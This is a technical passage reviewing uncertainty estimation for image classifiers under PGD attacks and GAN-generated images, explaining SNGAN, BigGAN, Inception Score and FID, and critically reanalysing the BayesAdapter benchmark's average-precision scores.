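Attackers can also target an OOD detector by perturbing images that are already OOD. A photograph of a house number has no correct CIFAR-10 label, so the attacker tries to lower the classifier's uncertainty until the detector classifies the image as in-distribution. The positives in this test are perturbed OOD images, whereas the usual adversarial test uses perturbed versions of the classifier's own test images.

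Kopetzki and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates from CIFAR-10 models could still separate CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers after adversarial attacks. Without an attack, PostNet separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.870. Perturbing the house numbers to make them seem familiar lowered the AUROC to 0.543 within a radius of 0.2 and to 0.194 at radius 4. Perturbing the CIFAR-10 photographs to make them seem unfamiliar lowered it to 0.097 at radius 4.

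Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in Bayesian networks. On an even mix of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, the three methods had an average selective accuracy between 77.5% and 80.5%. After a PGD attack on the uncertainty of the SVHN images, all three scored between 15.2% and 15.3%, essentially the minimum. A single-step attack only lowered the scores to between 73% and 78%. HMC was again more robust on digits, where its score fell from 83.9% to 47.2%, slightly worse than random rejection.

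Making a model more robust on familiar images can make it less robust on out-of-distribution (OOD) images, and vice versa. Kopetzki and colleagues used a technique that guarantees a model's decision will stay the same under every perturbation up to a certain size. At the smallest noise setting, PostNet correctly recognised 99.3% of the SVHN images as OOD with this guarantee, but only 23.6% of the CIFAR-10 images as familiar. For PriorNet, the figures were 3.7% and 83.2%. Several kinds of robust training changed the balance between the two, but none made a model reliably robust on both.

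A good score on ordinary OOD images is therefore weak evidence that a detector will also catch deliberately altered ones. PostNet, for example, recognised unaltered house numbers well but ranked successful PGD images near the bottom.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still disagrees about whether attacks raise or lower uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* found that attacks usually lower CLIP's entropy. It reports that further training on PGD images with a budget of 2/255, using a method designed to keep the model's uncertainty realistic, corrected this overconfidence. This is consistent with the LiBRe results, in that special training can make uncertainty respond to attacks when ordinary training does not.

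*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) examined a classifier that labels images as natural or AI-generated. It made only 33 errors on the unmodified test images. Under PGD attacks, it became overconfident in the "natural" label and misclassified many generated images. These mistakes have low entropy, so they are hard to detect from the class probabilities.

Two studies report the opposite. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a classifier for landmines and unexploded ordnance correctly labelled a clean image with an uncertainty of 0.222. It misclassified the PGD and FGSM versions of the image, but with substantially higher uncertainty, which rose more under PGD than under FGSM. These are individual examples, so they show that uncertainty can rise under PGD but not how often it does.

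*AEGIS* (2026) tested an evidential classifier, a Dirichlet-based model of the same type as EvNet, on five kinds of attack. Average predictive entropy was higher on the attacked images under all five, reaching 1.45 under PGD. But in the 2020 study, EvNet scored below chance on CIFAR-10 at every attack radius. The two results aren't directly comparable, because average entropy can rise even if many attacked images still have lower entropy than the clean ones. A ranking metric such as AP would show how much the two groups overlap.

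*USAD* (2026) combines uncertainty with statistical detection, and its results improve as attacks get stronger. Its detection score against the basic iterative method was 0.196 at a budget of 1, 0.961 at 3, and 1.000 from 6 upwards. An earlier statistical method scored 0.305 at a budget of 3 and 0.970 at 8. The Dirichlet models' scores on CIFAR-10 instead fell towards the minimum as attacks got stronger. A likely reason is that a statistical detector can pick up any systematic difference from clean images, including unusually low uncertainty, while ranking images from most to least uncertain counts low uncertainty as evidence that an image is clean.

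## How SNGAN and BigGAN images are made and how a classifier sees them

PGD starts from a real photograph, whereas a GAN's generator makes an image from a list of random numbers. The generator normally has no connection to the classifier under test. *BayesAdapter* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used two generators from 2018, SNGAN for fake CIFAR-10 images and BigGAN for fake ImageNet images. Whether a classifier should be uncertain about these images depends on how well the generator works and on how the experimenter draws the random numbers.

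### Training a generator against a discriminator

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ takes a list of random numbers $z$, often 128 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the image is real. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, write the standard objective as

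$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ln D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln(1-D(G(z)))\big]$$

where $x$ is a real image. Training alternates between the two networks. A discriminator step raises this quantity by moving $D$ towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. A generator step changes $G$ so that $D$ gives its images higher values. The generator never takes a photograph as input, so everything it learns about photographs comes through the discriminator's gradient.

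For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{q(x)}{q(x)+p_G(x)}$$

where $q$ is the probability density of real images and $p_G$ that of generated ones. An image that is four times as likely to come from the real source gets a value of 0.8. If the generator matched the real distribution exactly, $D^*$ would be 0.5 for every image, and no detector of any kind could beat chance. A generator can therefore be too good for this kind of test, and any score above chance depends on the generator's remaining faults.

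### Spectral normalisation in SNGAN

GAN training often fails when the discriminator becomes too accurate. If real and generated images don't overlap, some discriminator separates them perfectly, and its output is constant near each image. The gradient there is zero, so the generator stops improving.

SNGAN prevents this by limiting how steeply the discriminator's output can change. Miyato and colleagues measure how much a layer's weight matrix $W$ can stretch a vector, and divide the matrix by that amount:

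$$\bar W = \frac{W}{\sigma(W)}, \qquad \sigma(W) = \max_{h \neq 0} \frac{\lVert Wh\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The spectral norm $\sigma(W)$ is the matrix's largest singular value. Dividing by it turns a matrix that stretches one direction by 4 and another by 1 into one that stretches them by 1 and 0.25. If every layer is rescaled this way and the functions between layers don't stretch distances either (ReLU doesn't), the discriminator's outputs for two images, before the final activation, can't differ by more than the distance between the images. The output therefore changes gradually between real and generated images, which gives the generator a usable gradient. Computing $\sigma(W)$ exactly at every step would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues estimate it with a fast iterative method.

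The original SNGAN for CIFAR-10 did not use class labels, so it generated each image without a specified class. A later version takes a class label as input. Both are called SNGAN, but only the later version gives each image an intended label to compare with a classifier's prediction.

### Labels, scale and truncated noise in BigGAN

*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which was built for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Its generator takes noise and a class label. The label selects a learned list of 128 numbers, which sets the scale and offset of the values in the generator's layers. The discriminator also receives the label, and its output is higher when an image's features match a learned vector for that class. This encourages the generator to make images that resemble a class prototype, which are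 probably easy for other classifiers to recognize too.

Much of BigGAN's improvement came from scale. Brock and colleagues increased the number of images per training step in an earlier GAN from 256 to 2,048, which raised its Inception Score, a measure of image quality, from 52.5 to 76.9. Making the layers 50% wider raised the score to 93.0. BigGAN also uses spectral normalisation in both networks. Training still became unstable and eventually collapsed, so Brock and colleagues used copies of the networks saved shortly before the collapse.

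BigGAN's third feature, the *truncation trick*, applies only when someone generates images. The generator trains on noise from a normal distribution, but during generation the user redraws any number whose magnitude exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 2 keeps about 95% of draws, while a threshold of 0.5 keeps only 38%, all close to zero. As the threshold falls, the images approach the generator's most typical output for the class, so they look better individually but more alike.

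Truncation doesn't work with every generator, because truncated noise differs from the noise used in training. Some of the larger models produced images with saturated colours. A penalty that makes the generator smoother raised the share of models that worked with truncation from 16% to 60%.

### The Inception Score rewards low entropy

The Inception Score (IS) is a popular measure of a generator's quality. It uses Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's output for a generated image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average output over all the generated images, then

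$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) splits it into entropy terms, which gives

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H\big[p(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[H\big[p(y\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

This has the same form as mutual information in a Bayesian classifier, except that the average runs over images instead of weight samples. The first term is high when the images cover many classes. The second term is the classifier's mean entropy on individual images, and a higher value lowers the score. With a thousand classes, the highest possible score is 1,000, which occurs when the images cover all classes equally and the classifier is certain about each image.

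A high Inception Score therefore requires images on which a classifier's predictions have low entropy, whereas the detection test requires high uncertainty on the same images. The first term in the equation can't exceed $\ln 1000$, so the mean entropy is at most $\ln(1000/\mathrm{IS})$, with equality if the predictions cover the classes evenly. The table applies this formula to the scores that Brock and colleagues reported for BigGAN at 256 × 256 pixels.

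| Images | Inception Score | Mean entropy if classes are even (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, no truncation | 142 | 1.95 |
| BigGAN, truncated to match real photographs | 233 | 1.46 |
| BigGAN, truncated for the highest score | 291 | 1.23 |
| Real photographs | 233 | 1.46 |

Inception's predictions are, on average, more uncertain for images generated without truncation than for photographs, and less uncertain for images generated with strong truncation. The same generator can therefore supply test images that should rank above or below the photographs in uncertainty, depending on the truncation setting. A deeper version, BigGAN-deep, reached an Inception Score of 317, which corresponds to a mean entropy of 1.15.

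Deng and colleagues found that a variational network gave BigGAN images systematically lower mutual information than ordinary ImageNet photographs, and concluded that the network's uncertainty estimates were unreliable. They don't report a truncation setting. If they used strong truncation, one would expect low uncertainty based on the Inception Score. If they used none, the result is more surprising and would be better evidence of a fault in the network. Entropy under Inception is only a rough guide, because they tested a different network and measured disagreement rather than entropy.

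For CIFAR-10, the Inception Score is much less informative about the classifier under test. The original SNGAN paper reports a best score of 8.22, compared with 11.24 for real images. The maximum score with a ten-class classifier is 10, so real images can exceed it only because Inception assigns them to ImageNet's thousand classes. The entropy of Inception's prediction for a small picture of a truck may have little to do with the entropy of a CIFAR-10 classifier's prediction.

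Selecting generators by Inception Score can also favour images that exploit the classifier. *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) describes slightly altered GAN images that scored 900 out of a possible 1,000 but looked no more natural than the originals. At that score, the mean entropy of the classifier's predictions is at most 0.11 nats. According to the note, even choosing among finished models by this score will tend to favour ones that produce adversarial examples. Selection can therefore produce some of PGD's effect on entropy without anyone running PGD.

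### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Inception Score never uses a real image. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. As *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes, the usual method takes 2,048 feature values per image from just before Inception's final layer and fits one Gaussian to the real images' features and another to the generated images'. With means $m_r, m_g$ and covariances $C_r, C_g$, the distance is

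$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m_r-m_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

For a single feature, the Fréchet Inception distance (FID) is the squared difference in means between real and generated images plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 on generated ones, FID is 2.

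SNGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 was 21.7, compared with 7.8 for real images. On ImageNet at 128 × 128 pixels, Brock and colleagues report FIDs of 27.6 for SNGAN and 8.7 for BigGAN without truncation. Moderate truncation lowered BigGAN's FID to 7.7, but the setting with the highest Inception Score raised it to 25 because the images varied too little.

FID misses any difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged. For example, a feature that takes only the values 1 and −1, equally often, has the same mean and variance as a standard normal feature, so the distance between them is zero even though their distributions are very different. FID also describes a whole set of images, while an uncertainty score has to rank individual images. A set of slightly imperfect images could have the same FID as a set of mostly excellent images with a few very bad ones, but a detector would rank the images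 in the two sets very differently.

FID also does not separate poor quality from lack of variety. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018), in *How good is my GAN?*, added noise to the CIFAR-10 training images and got an FID of 27.1. For a random tenth of the images with the same noise, FID was only slightly higher, at 29.6. A classifier trained on real images recognised 95% of the images in each set, but training on the smaller set gave an accuracy of 80%, compared with 91% for the full set.

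Small samples are also a problem for FID. In a comparison on ImageNet, *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID clearly distinguished generated images from real ones only with more than 2,000 images. Deng and colleagues tested on 1,000 BigGAN images, so FID would be of little use for judging that set.

### Whether generated images are out of distribution

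An image's differences from the training photographs should matter for a classifier, rather than its source. Every generated image is literally OOD because it comes from a generator and not from the source of the training photographs, but this would also be true of images from a perfect generator, which would be indistinguishable from photographs. GAN samples differ from the training photographs in at least three ways.

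Some samples show a recognisable object of a known class. For example, a generator asked for a red fox may produce a convincing one. The classifier should then predict "red fox" with low predictive entropy and low mutual information, as it would for a new photograph of a red fox. But the image still counts as a positive when AP is calculated, so its low uncertainty score reduces AP.

Malformed objects are more like the OOD images the test is meant to contain. Brock and colleagues observed *class leakage* in partly trained models, where an image of one class has properties of another. They also found crowds and human faces much harder to generate than dogs, which are common in ImageNet and identifiable largely by texture. If an image mixes two classes, predictive entropy should be high because neither label is clearly right. Mutual information should be high for an image unlike anything in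 the training data, because the data don't determine the prediction. For a dog with five legs, mutual information could reasonably rise while predictive entropy stays low, because "dog" is still clearly the right label.

The remaining samples look normal but carry a statistical trace of the generator. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) reported near-perfect accuracy at telling real images from GAN images with tests that worked directly on pixels. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) used generators to recreate 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. A network trained to tell the photographs from the recreations did so with very high confidence, although people found it hard. In a strict statistical sense, these generated images are OOD. But the trace is irrelevant to classifying animals and doesn't make the label any less certain. An animal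 classifier's uncertainty should therefore stay low, and a detector trained for that purpose should find the fakes.

Deng and colleagues describe the samples as "realistic, malicious" data, which suggests they want a system to reject fakes regardless of what the images show. That goal is sensible, but it concerns where an image came from, and Li, Lu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the label doesn't measure this. A low AP on generated images is clear evidence of poor uncertainty estimates only to the extent that the images are malformed, so it helps to know how many are.

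### GAN-test and GAN-train

Shmelkov and colleagues proposed two measurements that need only a standard classifier and a generator with class labels. *GAN-test* trains the classifier on real images and measures how often it gives generated images their intended label. *GAN-train* trains the classifier on generated images and tests it on real ones. GAN-test mainly reflects whether individual images are recognisable. A high GAN-train score also requires variety, since a classifier trained on cats in only one pose will miss most real cats.

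They obtained the following accuracies for the version of SNGAN with labels. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained and tested on real images.

| Dataset | GAN-test | GAN-train | Real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 82.2% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 45.0% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 pixels | 39.5% | 9.3% | 59.1% |

GAN-test is the more relevant of the two because, as in an uncertainty test, the classifier trains on real images and then receives generated ones. On CIFAR-10, the classifier recognised SNGAN's images almost as often as real ones, so most of them seem to show recognisable objects of known classes. On ImageNet, it assigned the intended class to only two in five of SNGAN's images, so malformed images are probably much more common there.

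Suppose that the 12.7% of CIFAR-10 samples with the wrong prediction are all malformed, and that a classifier is more uncertain about them than about any other image, but no more uncertain about the other fakes than about photographs. Its AP on 10,000 fakes and 10,000 photographs would be roughly 0.62. Under these assumptions, the classifier's uncertainty is exactly right, but its score looks mediocre. To score higher, it would have to be uncertain about recognisable objects.

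The 12.7% is not a reliable count of malformed images, because the classifier also gets 7.2% of real images wrong and a generator given the label "cat" may produce a well-formed dog. GAN-test checks only the predicted class, not the confidence. It also ignores variety, so a generator that had memorised one training image per class could get an excellent score.

People and classifiers can also disagree about which images are good. Shmelkov and colleagues showed five people pairs of generated CIFAR-100 images, one from SNGAN and one from another GAN, WGAN-GP. The participants preferred SNGAN's image in 230 of 500 pairs, which is consistent with guessing. The classifier recognised 59.4% of SNGAN's images and 40.4% of WGAN-GP's. Looking at samples is therefore a poor way to decide how uncertain a classifier should be about them.

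### The Classification Accuracy Score

*Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) applied the GAN-train idea to larger generators. Its Classification Accuracy Score (CAS) is the accuracy on real test images of a classifier trained only on generated images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.6% with real training images to 71.9% with BigGAN images. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, it fell from 73.1% with real training images to 42.7% with BigGAN-deep images, a relative fall of 41.6%. The paper's abstract mistakenly reports this figure as the fall in top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five most probable).

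The average hides large differences between classes. For six classes, including red fox, African elephant and strawberry, a classifier trained on BigGAN-deep's images was slightly more accurate than one trained on real photographs. For balloon, paddlewheel, pencil sharpener and spatula, the classifier trained on generated images got every real photograph wrong. An uncertainty test that draws generated images from all classes mixes these extremes, so its result depends partly on which classes the experimenter samples.

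The effect of truncation on BigGAN-deep is the most useful result for interpreting an uncertainty test. Ravuri and Vinyals redraw noise values outside the range $-2\tau$ to $2\tau$, so their $\tau = 1$ corresponds to a threshold of 2 in the original description. The table also includes VQ-VAE-2, a different kind of model that can compress and reconstruct a photograph.

| Training images | Inception Score | FID | CAS |
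|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, $\tau = 0.2$ | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, $\tau = 0.5$ | 316 | 14.4 | 15.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, $\tau = 1.0$ | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, $\tau = 1.5$ | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, $\tau = 2.0$ | 50 | 28.7 | 41.0% |
| VQ-VAE-2 reconstructions | 204 | 8.7 | 69.9% |
| Real photographs | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1% |

The images at $\tau = 0.2$ have the highest Inception Score in the table, so Inception labels them with very low entropy. They are nearly useless as training data because they show little of each class's variety. The set clearly differs from a set of photographs, but each image can be typical of its class. An uncertainty score that processes one image at a time can't detect that the set is too uniform, and it would be wrong to expect high uncertainty for these images.

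The real photographs here score 332 because Ravuri and Vinyals scored training photographs, which Inception had probably trained on and was more confident about. Brock and colleagues used validation photographs, which score 233. An uncertainty test uses photographs that the classifier hasn't trained on, so 233 is the fairer comparison. By that standard, the images at $\tau = 0.5$ already have lower entropy than real ones.

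FID is also a poor guide to how close a generated image is to the training data in the ways that matter for classification. In the VQ-VAE-2 row, the reconstructions look nearly identical to the original photographs and are almost as good for training, yet their FID is worse than that of BigGAN-deep at $\tau = 1$, whose CAS is 31 percentage points lower.

### Newer generators

Since 2022, text-to-image models have largely replaced GANs for this kind of work. Most are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a written description. How their images compare with BigGAN's depends on whether the model was trained on the classifier's dataset. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (2023) fine-tuned a diffusion model on ImageNet and got a much higher CAS than earlier generators, though still lower than real photographs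 get.

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend in general-purpose models. The study generated images of 200 ImageNet classes with thirteen models released between 2022 and 2025. Classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to recognise fewer real photographs. In a separate test of object detection, training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, gave a detection score of 11.9, compared with 3.1 for Qwen-Image, one of the newest, and 20.2 for real photographs. Yet classifiers trained on real photographs labelled newer models' images more accurately. Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute this pattern to poor fine texture and a narrow, polished style that covers little of the variety in real photographs. Strongly truncated BigGAN images are likewise easy to classify individually but too similar as a set.

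Small images show a similar pattern, though it depends on the classifier. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) used three models from late 2025 to make 60,000 images of the CIFAR-10 classes and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. The best classifier trained on real CIFAR-10 images labelled 96.9% of the generated images correctly, compared with 98.8% of real ones. ResNet-50, an older design, labelled 84.7% of the generated images correctly, compared with 93.7% of real ones. This nine-point gap is wider than the 5.5 points that Shmelkov and colleagues measured for SNGAN with a different classifier, so newer images aren't necessarily easier for every network.

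The new images are further from CIFAR-10 than SNGAN's by FID (35.2 against 21.7), although the two studies may have computed FID differently. This is expected, since SNGAN trained on CIFAR-10 itself, while the newer models generated images from written prompts. Khan and colleagues estimated that only 24% of their images fall within the region of feature space occupied by real CIFAR-10 images. Most of the images are OOD by that measure, even though a good classifier names the object correctly in almost all of them.

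## The PGD, SNGAN and BigGAN benchmark and its scores

BayesAdapter turns a trained classifier into a Bayesian one, and its preprints test whether the resulting model is uncertain about PGD images and GAN fakes. On PGD images, an ordinary network, a deep ensemble and several Bayesian networks scored badly, while BayesAdapter with uncertainty regularisation had an average precision (AP) close to 1. Most of the bad scores were near the lowest possible AP, which means the rankings were nearly reversed rather than random. The high-scoring model had trained on noisy photographs and on fakes from the same generators used in the test.

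### From a trained network to a Bayesian one

Deng and colleagues start from an ordinary trained network, which they call MAP (for *maximum a posteriori*, since training with the usual penalty on large weights finds a single most probable setting). They replace each weight with a Gaussian centred on its trained value, and draw samples as

$$w = \mu + e^{\psi}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

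Here $\mu$ starts at the trained weight and $\psi$ at a random value between −6 and −5, so the standard deviations start between 0.0025 and 0.0067. A few more passes through the training data with the usual variational loss then adjust both. During these passes, each image in a batch gets its own sample of the weights, which makes the gradients much less noisy than sharing one sample would.

This takes less time than training a variational network from scratch. On ImageNet, one pass of Bayesian training took about 2.1 times as long as an ordinary pass. Ninety ordinary passes followed by twelve Bayesian ones therefore take about as long as 115 ordinary passes, while ninety Bayesian passes take about as long as 189. Starting from a downloaded trained network also saves the first ninety passes.

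The version with one Gaussian per weight is called *mean-field*. A later alternative, the *parameter-sharing ensemble*, keeps 20 versions of each weight matrix but stores them compactly:

$$W^{(c)} = \big(l^{(c)} r^{(c)}\big) \circ \bar W, \qquad c = 1,\dots,20$$

All 20 versions share $\bar W$, and each multiplies it entry by entry with its own matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. In the published paper, Deng and colleagues report that this increased an ImageNet network from 25.6 million parameters to 27.2 million. Twenty separate networks would need about 511 million.

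Both kinds of posterior are built from one trained network, so their weight samples are probably more alike than separately trained networks. If they are, an attack that fools one sample will usually fool the others.

### Test images and ranking

The CIFAR-10 classifier is a wide-ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual width, and the ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50. Version 4 of the preprint gives these settings for the suspect images:

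| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD budget | 0.031 | 16/255 |
| PGD steps | 20 steps of 0.003 | 20 steps of 1/255 |
| Generated test images | 10,000 from SNGAN | 1,000 from BigGAN |

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so the CIFAR-10 budget is almost exactly 8/255. Twenty steps of 0.003 can move a pixel by 0.060, slightly less than the 0.062 width of the allowed range. On ImageNet, the steps add up to 20/255 and the allowed range is 32/255 wide, so the attack cannot always use its full budget, but it appears from the scores to have been strong enough.

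Deng and colleagues attack the averaged prediction of 20 weight samples, so the adversarial images are made specifically for each Bayesian model. They then draw 20 samples to compute the mutual information of every image, label the suspect images 1 and the ordinary test images 0, and calculate AP.

The experimenters chose AP because they consider it more suitable than AUROC under class imbalance, a popular argument that fits this benchmark poorly. CIFAR-10 has no imbalance, since there are as many fakes as test photographs, 10,000 of each. ImageNet is imbalanced only because the experimenters generated 1,000 BigGAN images, when they could have generated as many as they wanted.

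### The published scores

| Method | PGD, CIFAR-10 | PGD, ImageNet | SNGAN, CIFAR-10 | BigGAN, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 0.307 | 0.308 | 0.800 | 0.010 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.308 | 0.311 | 0.800 | 0.015 |
| MC dropout | 0.308 | 0.309 | 0.803 | 0.012 |
| Variational, from scratch | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.799 | 0.021 |
| BayesAdapter, mean-field, no regularisation | 0.307 | 0.387 | 0.806 | 0.013 |
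| Deep ensemble | 0.427 | – | 0.812 | – |
| BayesAdapter, mean-field, regularised | 0.985 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 0.848 |

The deep ensemble and the regularised CIFAR-10 scores are from version 4. The Laplace, dropout and unregularised variational rows are from an earlier version, in which the regularised model scored 0.993 and 0.994 on CIFAR-10. The ensemble has five networks. Deng and colleagues did not train an ensemble for ImageNet because of the resources required.

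Most methods have an AP of about 30% on PGD images, 80% on SNGAN images and 1% on BigGAN images, but these scores are not the percentages of images that the methods find.

### PGD scores at the floor

PGD makes one adversarial image from each photograph, so a test set would naturally contain equal numbers of both. Random ranking would then give an AP of 0.5, and the lowest possible AP is 0.307. Five of the six methods without regularisation score 0.307 or 0.308 on CIFAR-10, which means they rank nearly every adversarial image below nearly every clean one.

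A given AP limits how high the AUROC can be. With 10,000 images of each kind, an AP that rounds to 0.307 allows an AUROC of at most about 0.02. So if someone picked a random PGD image and a random photograph, the classifier would be more uncertain about the photograph at least 98 times in 100.

So these models' uncertainty scores separate PGD-altered images from unaltered photographs well, but they rank the altered images as less uncertain. We would expect this from an attack that drives all the weight samples to the same confident mistake. Anyone using these scores to reject uncertain images would do worse than with a random ranking, because they would discard the good photographs first.

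The deep ensemble's 0.427 is well above the floor but still below chance. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, an AP this low means the AUROC is also below 0.5, so the ranking is poor overall and not only at the top. Attacking one member of an ensemble can leave the other members disagreeing, which raises mutual information. If the PGD attack here targeted the ensemble's averaged prediction, as it did for the Bayesian networks, it removed most of that advantage. Even so, five separately trained networks are apparently somewhat harder to push to the same answer than samples around a single network.

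The unregularised mean-field model scored 0.387 on ImageNet, well above the other methods in its column but still below chance. Differences such as 0.308 versus 0.311 are too small to interpret.

Calibration error does not reveal these failures. In the earlier version, the variational network trained from scratch had the lowest expected calibration error on CIFAR-10, at 0.0055, compared with 0.0198 for the single network, but both had the minimum average precision on PGD images.

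### How many photographs faced the BigGAN images

The lowest possible score in the BigGAN column depends on the number of real photographs in the test, which Deng and colleagues do not state. It would be 0.307 with 1,000 photographs and 0.047 with 10,000, so a score of 0.010 would be impossible in either case.

With fewer than about 47,000 photographs in the test, the floor would be too high for a score that rounds to 0.010. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000, so the 1,000 fakes were almost certainly ranked against all of it. This remains an inference, and the README of the official BayesAdapter code doesn't cover the detection test.

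With 1,000 fakes and 50,000 photographs, average precision is 0.0099 for a fully reversed ranking, which places every fake below every photograph, and 0.0196 for a random one. The single network scores 0.010, which is at the minimum, and the variational network trained from scratch scores 0.021, which is about chance. Most readers would overlook the difference between a reversed ranking and a random one because it is only about 0.01.

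Even the score of 0.021 might not reflect a random ranking. Each fake at the top of the list contributes 1/1,000 to AP, however badly the others rank. If eleven fakes came first and the other 989 came after every photograph, AP would also be 0.021. A handful of grotesque BigGAN images could produce this, so the difference between 0.010 and 0.021 is weak evidence of how the two models rank typical fakes.

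By contrast, the imbalance makes the regularised model's 0.848 look weaker than it is. This test is much harder than the one on PGD images, where the same model scored 0.964. If a threshold catches 850 of the 1,000 fakes and wrongly flags 150 photographs, precision is 0.85, even though only 0.3% of the photographs were flagged. With equal numbers of fakes and photographs, precision at the same threshold would be 0.996.

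### The single network uses a different score

MAP uses a single network, for which mutual information is always zero, so Deng and colleagues rank the images by predictive entropy for MAP and by mutual information for all the other methods.

The table confirms that MAP's scores come from something other than mutual information. If every image had the same uncertainty, AP on CIFAR-10 would be 0.5 with software that handles ties correctly, 0.307 or 1 with software that breaks ties by storage order, and 0.75 with straight-line interpolation. MAP's PGD score alone would not rule out a constant uncertainty, but its score of 0.800 on the SNGAN images does, because it matches none of these values.

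As a result, the comparison between MAP and the Bayesian methods changes both the model and the uncertainty score. A Bayesian network might have done better or worse than MAP if both had used predictive entropy. This probably matters little for PGD images, since mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy and a very confident average prediction makes both low. On the GAN images, the methods differ by only a few thousandths, so the choice of uncertainty score could easily account for their ranking.

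### Opposite results for SNGAN and BigGAN

Without regularisation, every method scores well above chance on SNGAN images, but on BigGAN images the scores range from the lowest possible to about chance. The switch between entropy and mutual information cannot explain this difference, because both measures show the same pattern.

The SNGAN scores are also similar, from 0.799 for the variational network to 0.812 for the ensemble. A single network does as well as most of the Bayesian methods. On this test, the score seems to depend much more on the images and the training data than on the method used to approximate the posterior.

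The generators are one likely reason for the different directions. Truncated BigGAN images can be easier for a classifier than real photographs, and the truncation setting in this benchmark is unknown. SNGAN's CIFAR-10 images have more visible faults. Still, if the classifier had been unusually uncertain only about the one in eight SNGAN images that a standard classifier mislabels, AP would have been roughly 0.62. A score of 0.80 suggests that the classifier was also more uncertain about many fakes with a recognisable object.

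The real photographs affect the scores just as much, because they are ranked together with the other images. The CIFAR-10 network classifies 96.9% of its test images correctly, with an average loss of 0.13. The ImageNet network classifies 76.1% correctly, with an average loss of 0.96. A slightly odd picture of a truck stands out among CIFAR-10 photographs, which are easy for the network to classify. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects or belong to classes that are hard to tell apart, so they are harder to classify than a centred, typical BigGAN dog. In the published paper, Deng and colleagues sort the ImageNet validation photographs by their mutual information under mean-field BayesAdapter. Half are above 0.062 and a tenth are above 0.37.

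These two explanations probably account for the direction of the BigGAN result, but its size is surprising. With 50,000 photographs, MAP's score of 0.010 implies an AUROC of at most about 0.15. The network must have been more confident about the typical fake than about most photographs, including many easy ones. Even strong truncation lowers the average entropy of BigGAN images only modestly below that of photographs, at least when measured with Inception. That difference doesn't seem large enough to produce such a lopsided ranking.

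Another ImageNet score in the earlier version is also oddly low. Deng and colleagues used a separate network, ResNet-152, to make FGSM images from 1,000 validation photographs. The single ResNet-50 scored 0.011 on them, again close to the lowest possible score if the negatives were the full validation set. Single-step attacks usually raise entropy, and transferred ones often fail to fool the second network, so the score should be at or above chance. In both odd results, the suspect set contained 1,000 ImageNet images, and an unreported detail in how those sets were chosen, prepared or scored could be responsible. Repeating the BigGAN test at several truncation thresholds, with the counts stated, would settle much of this.

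### The uncertainty regulariser

Deng and colleagues conclude from the low scores that variational networks seldom give reliable uncertainty on realistic suspect images, and they add a term to the training objective to correct it. For a batch of $m$ images on which the model should be uncertain, training also maximises

$$L_{\text{unc}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min\big(\mathrm{MI}(x_j),\,\gamma\big)$$

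The term rewards disagreement between weight samples on these images, up to the threshold $\gamma$. Raising an image's mutual information above $\gamma$ adds no reward, so training can focus on the other images. The threshold is 0.75 because ordinary images usually had mutual information below that.

Some of the extra images are training photographs with uniform random noise added. They stand in for adversarial images and take much less computation to make than running PGD. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the noise has the same budget as the PGD attack in the test. The rest are 1,000 images from the generator that also supplies the test fakes, with random blurring, JPEG compression and similar changes to make them more varied.

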